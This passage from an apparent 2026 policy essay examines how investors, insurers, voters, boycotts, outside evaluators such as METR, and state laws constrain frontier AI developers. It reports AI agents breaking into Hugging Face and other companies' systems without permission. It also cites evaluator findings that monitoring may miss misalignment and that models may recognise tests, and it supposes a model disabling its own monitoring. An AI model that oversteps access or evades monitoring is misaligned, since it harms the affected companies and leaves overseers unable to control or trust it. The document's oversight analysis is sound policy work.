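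There is very little evidence on how share prices respond to safety incidents. OpenAI is not listed, so it had no public share price that could change when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Alphabet and Meta are listed, but AI models are only part of their business, so the effect of one incident is hard to isolate. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that four of its models had entered real companies' systems without permission, and three weeks later it sold its shares above the expected range. The incidents evidently did not deter buyers, although nobody knows what buyers would have paid if the incidents had not happened.

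In the best-known case of investors reacting to a safety measure, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after the company announced the training delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have thought that better security would protect the business. They may also have been responding to rumours that weekend, not confirmed by the company, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The shares were also in only their second week of trading, when prices tend to swing. The rise counts against the idea that investors always punish caution, but one morning's trading can't show that they reward it.

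AI stocks also fell in autumn 2026, and Anthropic's shares were not yet trading for most of that time. A market-wide swing can easily hide or exaggerate the effect of one company's news. A fair test of the November delay's effect would compare the change in Anthropic's share price with those of other AI companies on the same day, and would need several such announcements to rule out coincidence.

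### Funds that own a piece of everything

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run funds that hold shares in almost every large listed company. These funds can't avoid a disaster by choosing different shares, so their managers should care about the damage one company does to the others.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of every company in a $60 trillion stock market, including an AI developer worth $1 trillion. Releasing a model early would add $50 billion to the developer's value, but it could also cause a disaster that halves the value of the whole market. The developer's shares can lose at most $1 trillion, so an early release looks worthwhile to a founder who owns no other shares unless the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 20. The whole market would lose $30 trillion, so the fund should object if the chance is above about 1 in 600. If the chance were 1 in 200, an early release would make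 money on average for the founder but lose money for the fund.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because the fund also owns the developer's customers and suppliers. If the early release added $500 billion to the value of those companies, the fund should accept up to about a 1 in 55 chance of disaster. An investor that owns the whole market can therefore want a fast release too, especially if it thinks AI will make most businesses more profitable.

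Nobody can measure such a chance accurately, and in this example the answer depends on whether it is 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000. Share prices are also a poor guide. If a disaster killed most people or shut down the financial system, investors who had sold in time would have little use for their money, so the price may not fall even if many of them think the danger is real.

Fund managers also have their own incentives. Clients often judge them on the past year or two, so a manager who avoided AI shares because of a rare risk could lose clients long before anyone knew whether the worry was justified. Index funds hold shares for much longer, but they compete on low fees. An index fund that campaigned on AI safety would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every rival.

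Even a perfectly patient fund would ignore a lot of harm. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals in a poor country might kill thousands of people and hardly affect company profits anywhere. The fund works for its clients, and most people in the world own few shares or none.

Climate change is the closest precedent, since it also threatens the whole market. Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026) reports that support for climate-related shareholder proposals has declined in recent years, and that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have pulled back. It cites disappointing results and a political backlash in the US. The big funds may treat AI differently, because a disaster could come much sooner, but they haven't shown that they will. Even if they did, they couldn't outvote the founders of Meta, Alphabet or Anthropic.

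Analysts do consider some of the risk, although Rosenbacke and colleagues say that investors "have priced speed, not risk". An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* expects failures by AI agents to cost the company through lawsuits, regulation, security spending and lost trust. The analyst also counts "slower deployments", a form of caution, as a cost.

### Insurers

Insurers can push companies towards caution by refusing to cover careless ones or charging them more. This works when an insurer can estimate the likely claims and afford to pay them. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe might cost more than any single insurer, or even the whole industry, could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

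An insurer can also cap what it will pay, so it has little reason to worry about losses above the cap. The developer's own losses stop at bankruptcy, and victims and governments bear the rest. Insurers could be more useful for smaller, more frequent accidents, such as an AI agent damaging a customer's computer systems, because they would soon learn which safeguards reduce claims. No insurer is publicly known to have delayed the release of a frontier model.

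## Public opinion: customers, voters, recruits and local communities

People who own no shares in an AI company can still refuse to buy its products, work for it or live beside its data centres, and they can vote. These actions can stop a model only indirectly, because executives have to worry about cancelled subscriptions before they act on them, and voters have to elect someone who then passes a law. The delays below are rough estimates.

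| What people do | Who feels the pressure | Delay before it has an effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel a subscription | Executives in charge of products and sales | Days for an app, months for a large business contract |
| Turn down a job | Heads of research and the chief executive | Weeks or months |
| Vote | Legislators and governors | Up to two years until an election, then months or years until a law takes effect |
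| Oppose a data centre | Zoning boards, utility regulators and governors | Months to block a site, a year or more until the developer has fewer computers than it planned |
| Sign a petition | Legislators | No fixed time |

### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press co-founded. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, reports similar results. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup survey about local data centres.

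Two other polls measured how much data centres mattered to voters. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses an NBC News poll, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) covers the exit polls. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Poll | When and whom | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC | September 2026, US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
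| Navigator Research | October 2026, Americans | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |
| Gallup | May 2026, Americans | Would you favour or oppose an AI data centre in your community? | About 70% opposed |
| NBC News | October 2026, voters | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centres |
| Exit polls | November 2026, people who had just voted | How much did AI data centres matter to your vote? | A major factor or more for over half |

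NBC made people pick one issue, while the exit polls asked about data centres separately, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Reason adds that voters' main fear about data centres is higher electricity prices. Someone who told NBC that the cost of living mattered most may also have been angry about data centres.

People often don't act on these opinions. Most Republicans in the CBS exit polls opposed a new data centre in their area but still mostly voted for Republicans. Navigator Research found that even the heaviest users of AI want more regulation, though they evidently keep using it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few Americans think either party handles AI better, so voters who do care about it may not know whom to support. Telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast also requires no sacrifice.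 About half the people in the AP-NORC poll also thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation.

Young adults may matter most to the companies, since many future customers and recruits will come from this group. They are the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society (McClain 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*), and their concern is rising (Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

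### The ChatGPT boycott

In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon. Hours earlier, the government had broken with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, was already under way, partly over a political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it now grew quickly. The app-data firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose 295% in a day. Anthropic's Claude became the top free app on Apple's US chart.

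Within days Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added wording against using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. But the boycott achieved less than the 295% figure suggests. That figure means about four times as many people removed the app as on the day before, out of hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI also kept the contract. Some staff and outside lawyers had criticised the deal too, so customers don't deserve all the credit for the new wording.

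Customers could react because they had read about the contract and understood the issue. They would find it much harder to judge whether a new model's safety tests were good enough. Business customers tend to switch more slowly, because a firm that has built its software around one model has to test a replacement first. Many customers also want the most capable model available, so they may leave a developer that holds one back.

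### Recruits and the "race to the top"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) thinks recruits and customers can make the whole industry safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become "much more interested" in that practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

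The argument is plausible because researchers are scarce and a rival can copy a policy quickly. The boycott also fits it fairly well. Anthropic refused certain uses, some customers rewarded it, and OpenAI then added a restriction of its own. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks hiring, provides some outside evidence on recruits. It estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. But Anthropic was growing fast and its shares were gaining value, so safety may have been only one reason engineers moved there.

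It's harder to show that rivals then became safer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's first one in September 2023, but governments were also asking for such documents, and sixteen companies promised them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The low scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest that the documents were often thin. Competition for recruits also did not stop Anthropic from dropping its unconditional promise to pause.

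If the most safety-minded researchers all choose Anthropic, its competitors will have fewer people who will object to a dangerous release. Recruits can only reward what they can see, so companies have more reason to publish a safety policy than to follow it when doing so is expensive.

Amodei concedes that commercial competition can also cause a race to the bottom. Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, but the evidence about job candidates is his own recollection, and the company he runs benefits from the argument.

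Anthropic's November training delay is a cleaner test, because no law required it. If recruits and customers reward caution strongly enough, other developers should announce comparable delays over the next few months.

### The November 2026 midterms

Data centres were a prominent issue in the US elections of 3 November 2026. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned them, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stricter rules for data centres and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

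Candidates changed their positions before anyone voted. David Crowley, who won in Wisconsin, first opposed any moratorium and then supported one under pressure from a Republican opponent. Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro had courted data centres, but in August he stopped giving them priority for construction permits and restricted a tax exemption to those that met certain standards, as Levy (2026) reports in *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics*.

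The results don't show that AI decided the elections. Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as favourable to AI. But congressional Republicans tended to favour data centres, so many of those defeated in any bad year for the party would have had similar records. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. Democrats may also have used the issue more in districts that were difficult to win.

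New laws will take longer. *AI’s blue state reckoning is growing* (Hem, 2026) reports that Democrats gained full control of six state governments and plan to regulate data centres in the coming legislative sessions. Their plans mostly concern electricity, water and local consent. They would benefit communities near data centres but would not require developers to test their models more carefully.

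Two days after the vote, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds data centres and asked lawmakers for clear rules. The company had probably prepared at least some of this before the results came in, so the campaign is a more likely cause than the result. The commitments are separate from its decisions about training and releasing models.

### What the industry's money bought

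AI executives and investors spent heavily on the same elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

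Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Voters therefore heard from two groups with money from rival developers, including the group that wanted stricter rules.

The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The contest may still have taught other legislators that writing an AI law attracts opponents who spend heavily.

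AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races over the whole election cycle, but most of the Republicans they backed in the closest general-election races lost. The most they spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, whose opponent won after calling her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also counted money from cryptocurrency companies, and found that the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Republicans were losing across the country, so the money may have been wasted without making any candidate less popular.

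Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That may be true of close elections, but Leading the Future had put most of its general-election money into safe seats. A donation to a candidate who would have won anyway can still help a company be heard when Congress writes a law. If Congress passed the national rules that Leading the Future wants, the new state majorities could lose much of their power over AI companies.

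### Blocking a data centre

Local opposition has the most direct power, because a developer can't build without permission. Local ballots in November included 41 measures on data centres, most of them bans, moratoriums or zoning restrictions. Opponents of data centres won 39 by Reason's count and 40 by Stan's. In July, New York's governor had announced a one-year moratorium on new data centres, as Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to delay projects while they worked on protecting residents from higher electricity bills.

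When residents oppose a data centre, the developer can often build somewhere else. In October 2025 Microsoft abandoned a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. Three months later the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data centres. The objections kept the project out of Caledonia but probably had almost no effect on AI development.

Even nationwide opposition would act slowly. If a developer plans to double its computing power in a year and local votes block a tenth of the new capacity, it ends the year with 1.9 times its original computing power instead of twice. At that rate of growth, it reaches double about four weeks later. Meanwhile, it can train its next model on existing computers. A ban on data centres also restrains careful and careless developers equally, and the company that loses most may be the one that had planned to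 build there.

### Petitions and public attention

Team Human is a campaign led by online video creators, including Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt, who together have more than 300 million subscribers. Its statement, on the page *#TeamHuman*, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. A separate petition, Ekō's *The Human Statement*, asks for AI that people can understand and override. It had 340,000 signatures towards a target of a million.

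Team Human can reach people who never read about AI policy, and it sends each American signature to the signer's own representative. But subscribers overlap between channels, and watching a video takes less commitment than changing a vote. Nobody has publicly traced a law or a company's decision to either petition. Anthropic's delay in November followed a season of public campaigning, but also security incidents and warnings from its own staff. Amodei had argued for a slower pace earlier in the autumn.

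Secrecy makes it harder for the public to put pressure on developers. People can't boycott a developer over an internal model they don't know it is using. Customers and voters heard about the Hugging Face break-in only after OpenAI's agents had carried it out. A company that keeps a dangerous model for its own use may face less public pressure than one that releases a safer model.

Growing dependence on AI will probably weaken boycotts. A person can give up a chatbot for a week fairly easily, but a hospital or software company that has reorganised its work around AI can't easily stop using it. It can switch to another developer, but that helps only if the new developer is more careful.

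Public attention may also move on before legislators act. Reason says data centres were practically a non-issue as recently as 2025. Concern that grew this fast could fade as quickly if electricity prices fell or another crisis dominated the news. Elections have an advantage over boycotts because a law stays in force after people stop thinking about it. Advocacy groups can also prolong a dispute by suing.

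### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel gives a group of ordinary people time and expert advice to work through a question before they answer it. Pull The Plug, a British campaign, says in *About Us* that it wants the government to fund panels on AI and carry out their decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, proposes in *Shared Code* to bring panels into the companies themselves. A council of experts and members of the public could hold a seat on a developer's board or have its role set out in a contract, and its decisions "may or may not be binding".

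Developers have consulted the public on how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the answers. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from that work to the rules for its commercial models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and changed some of its written rules as a result. These exercises affected products, but the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt.

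No citizens' panel is publicly known to have made a decision that a frontier developer had to follow. The closest precedent is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta promised to follow its rulings on individual posts but treats its broader recommendations as advice. The board's members are appointed experts with no say over the release of Meta's AI models.

A panel would be poorly suited to deciding within two weeks whether to release a particular model, because its members would need confidential test results, help in understanding them and time to deliberate. They would be better suited to deciding in advance how much risk the public should accept and for what benefits, leaving the technical judgement to specialists. *Shared Code* also describes a "golden share", which would let an outside organisation stop a company that had broken certain promises.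 If a developer gave an organisation this power and required it to apply the panel's limits, the panel's decision would bind the developer.

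## Outside evaluators and auditors

Customers and voters can't examine an unreleased model, so they depend on someone who can. METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and reviews what developers say about their risks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. The team can warn the public about a dangerous model but has no power to stop it.

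### Testing, auditing and supervising

Outside oversight includes three jobs that need different access, though people tend to call them all "auditing". A tester finds out what a model can do. An auditor checks whether a company follows its own rules and whether its evidence supports its claims. A supervisor watches the company continuously and can order changes.

| | Tester | Auditor | Supervisor |
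| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs to see | The model and its written reasoning, ideally also a version without safeguards | Internal test results, incident records, release decisions and the staff who made them | Everything an auditor sees, plus plans for future training |
| When | Before release, and before wide use inside the company | At regular intervals and after incidents | All the time |
| Who should read the findings | Whoever decides on the release, then the public | The board, then the public | The authority that can act on them, with a public summary |
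| Can order a change | No | No | Yes |

METR's testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows what access and information an outside tester might get. METR could use the model and see its reasoning for ten business days (METR, 2026). Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee from the team that tracks AI's effect on the company's research. METR ran its own tests too, including a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

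Three weeks later, METR (2026) published a similar summary for Claude Opus 5.5, after another ten business days of access. METR examined whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, or would do so once staff used this model. It stated that it had not checked whether Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds or assessed the model's alignment. Someone who hears only that METR tested the model could easily assume it had done both. METR received no payment for either evaluation, but Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR approved the final text.

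METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was closer to an audit, because METR saw internal evidence that a tester with access only to the model would not have seen. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

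Auditing a company's safety claims is harder than auditing its accounts. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks it may be too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" such claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove, and that nobody has a settled way to measure the danger. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic surveyed its staff, but there is no standard for which answers would show that a model is safe. Cotra would rather have evaluators work like scientists, who form hypotheses and publish the evidence for and against them. The public may therefore learn more about compliance than about safety from the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

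### Embedded evaluators

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a more permanent arrangement in which every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators, outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access to its systems and staff. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei wants this to come first because any later agreement between companies to slow down would have to be verified. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei asked governments to require those competitors to do the same.

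Amodei compares the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The access is similar, but bank supervisors can also order changes, and none of the tasks on his list includes that power.

#### Accenture

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture would attack new models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly. Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source existed yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

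This fits badly with the criteria that Anthropic published four weeks later, under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The money alone probably won't make Accenture dependent. Even if Anthropic spent its whole $1 billion on fees, Accenture would receive about $200 million a year, well under 1% of its revenue. But the evaluators' jobs would depend on the contract, and a harsh report could damage a relationship that the rest of Accenture relies on for its tools. Enron's auditor had a similar conflict, since it also earned large consulting fees from Enron.

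#### METR

METR's team of six works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

Anthropic gives METR fairly generous publication terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

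Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests let a second evaluator check the first one's results, so the public doesn't have to rely on a single evaluator.

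#### Other developers

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which is a looser commitment than promising them employee-like access. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is looser still, because its promise of outside testing contains escape clauses.

These companies have given outside evaluators access for limited periods, though. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot study of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers' control. OpenAI also let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The pilot is encouraging because four competitors trusted the same evaluator with private information, but a month-long study can't show what a company does during the rest of the year.

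### What METR concluded in October

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The section, from Anthropic's August report, covers the risk that AI systems cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", and the review examined whether "low" was right for the company's models as of July.

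The three reviewers worked under older terms than METR's embedded team. They read only the internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed. It also argued that if they did have such misalignment, safeguards such as monitoring were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

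Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right about the overall risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

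This is much less reassuring than the headline agreement suggests. Limited capability is the one protection that Anthropic removes as it improves its models. If its methods can't reliably tell low risk from high risk, Anthropic could also rate the risk as low in its next report, after the danger has grown. Anthropic listed some of the same problems among the report's limitations, including that capabilities might change suddenly as models get bigger and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

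In May, METR followed the same pattern, accepting the conclusion but finding Anthropic's evidence inadequate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives both findings of the October review in a section heading, "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A company that wanted to advertise the result could quote only the second half.

### What readers can't see

The internal version of the risk report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this conclusion but couldn't show them the examples, so they had to trust METR's judgement.

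The problem was worse in November, when METR published two reports based on much deeper access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. The companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

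*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows why access to the private version mattered. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2", but its private central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

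Anthropic's public statement was true, and its doubts about the estimate gave it some reason for the wording. But most readers would not have guessed from it that the company was so close to a doubling. An outsider who could read both versions noticed the difference, and the public learned about it.

Anthropic had a legitimate reason for its redactions. It wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and helping every competitor speed up would be dangerous. But this reason can cover almost anything useful in a report on how AI speeds up research. The rule for this assessment also let Anthropic redact any non-public information, whereas the October terms for embedded evaluators list specific categories. METR may have agreed to the broader rule before those terms existed.

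METR made the redactions less of a problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. It also had the right to say whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material. Without that right, readers couldn't have told a well-supported conclusion from one based on evidence they couldn't see.

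This kind of trust is still fragile. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents, and outsiders cannot check. Cotra argues that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful evaluator from one chosen for being friendly to the developer. A second team with the same access would help, as would a government body that could read the unredacted version.

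### Can an evaluator do more than warn?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

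The point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily and can presumably end the arrangement. METR did its pre-release tests for free, so Anthropic could not have influenced them by threatening to stop paying, but METR needed Anthropic's permission to do the work at all. Even an evaluator with its own money would have to worry about losing access. This could make it cautious in ways nobody would notice, such as leaving a suspicion out of a report because the evidence wasn't quite conclusive.

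Staffing is also a problem. After finding that its models had broken into real systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of their activity. If METR's six people each read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, they would need more than 450 years to finish. Anthropic used a first scan to select 9.2 million transcripts, then had Claude review those. Outside evaluators also have to rely on automated searches, and if they use the company's tools, they may miss the same things the company does.

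Gyges goes further and says that offering METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The published reviews only weakly support that suspicion. METR twice called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, corrected the impression Anthropic had given the public of how fast research was going, and told readers that most of the best evidence was missing. A company looking for a friendly evaluator would not want reports like these. But the reviews can't show whether METR would be as blunt about a finding that threatened a major release.

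#### What warnings have changed

Preparing evidence for METR, an outside evaluator, exposed a mistake in Anthropic's first search for break-ins, without METR having to publish anything or order anyone to act. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were collecting material to send to METR in August when they discovered that the search had missed some transcripts. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. A much larger search followed and found no others as serious.

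METR's criticism of the February risk report also had an effect. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version and published a second review to cover those changes.

A public warning can also make it harder for a company to describe an incident in its own favour. Mowshowitz relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter. If an evaluator has read the transcripts and is free to publish, legislators can compare the company's account with another.

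But these examples involve reports and investigations, and none shows that a warning from METR stopped a training run or a release. Publicity also takes time. The October review appeared 97 days after the cut-off date for the models it assessed, and the November reports came 16 days later. If the estimate that major models appear about every 110 days is right, the public reads a review of one generation around the time the next arrives. A warning that depends on pressure from customers, investors or voters will then come too late for the model it concerns.

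#### The case against a veto

Letting METR halt a release would solve the problem of timing but create others. METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about what the evidence on research speed meant. With that uncertainty, six evaluators with a veto might block a safe model or approve a dangerous one, and the company could then blame them for its own decision.

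A veto would also raise a problem of legitimacy, because it would let METR, a small nonprofit that the public did not elect and cannot remove, decide how much risk everyone else should accept. It could also make evaluators less well informed. Employees who now talk to METR as colleagues might become guarded if one remark could stop a project they had worked on for a year.

These are good arguments against a permanent veto, but weaker ones against a short delay. An evaluator could have the right to delay a release for a week while a body with more legitimacy decides what to do. A mistaken delay would do little harm compared with a catastrophe, and the company would have a strong reason to provide the missing evidence quickly.

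### A pooled fund and a route for warnings

In his November essay, Amodei lists embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation, separate from testing and auditing. A law could specify who pays them. Under a pooled fund, every frontier developer might pay a fixed share of its revenue to an independent body, which would choose the evaluators and set their fees. Anthropic could then no longer cancel Accenture's contract to punish it for a harsh report, and Accenture would have less reason to please Anthropic.

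If all the developers disliked the evaluators' work, they could all cut their payments to a voluntary pool, so contributions would probably have to be compulsory. Government funding avoids this problem, but a government may be a developer's customer or its opponent in court. Evaluators funded by the US government, for example, would have struggled to look neutral during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

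An evaluator funded by either source could still lose its access. Anthropic could protect that access by promising it for a fixed term, such as two years, and letting only the Long-Term Benefit Trust end it early. The trust already approves the outside reviewers when it requests a review of a risk report.

Evaluators also need a route to someone who can act. Suppose METR finds that a model has been disabling its own monitoring a week before its planned release. The steps could work like this, with deadlines chosen for illustration:

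1. METR tells the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must answer in writing within two days.
2. If the answer doesn't resolve the concern, METR takes it directly to the trust and the board's safety and risk committee. At OpenAI the warning would go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release itself.
3. The release waits up to a week for that body's decision, and its members must give written reasons if they let the release go ahead.
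4. If METR still thinks the danger is serious, it publishes the fact that it objected, even if it has to leave out the technical details.
5. METR gives the full evidence to a public authority that can order the company to stop.

Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt the first four steps by contract. The fifth depends on whether the law gives an authority that power.

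## Governments, attorneys general and courts

METR could examine Anthropic's systems because Anthropic allowed it. A government doesn't need the company's consent. It can demand documents with a subpoena, an order that a court will enforce, and it can fine a company or make it change how it works. It can also bind all the developers in its territory at once. If a law delays models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, none of them can use the delay to win the others' customers, as OpenAI and Google can when Anthropic delays a model on its own.

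American lawmakers have mostly used this authority to make developers disclose information. Of the four laws compared below, only the European Union's lets a regulator take a model off the market.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

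The California column follows the copy of the statute in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Most of the New York column follows the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). New York's fine for a first violation comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and Illinois's audit rule comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). "Operations" are the calculations a developer uses to train a model.

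| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
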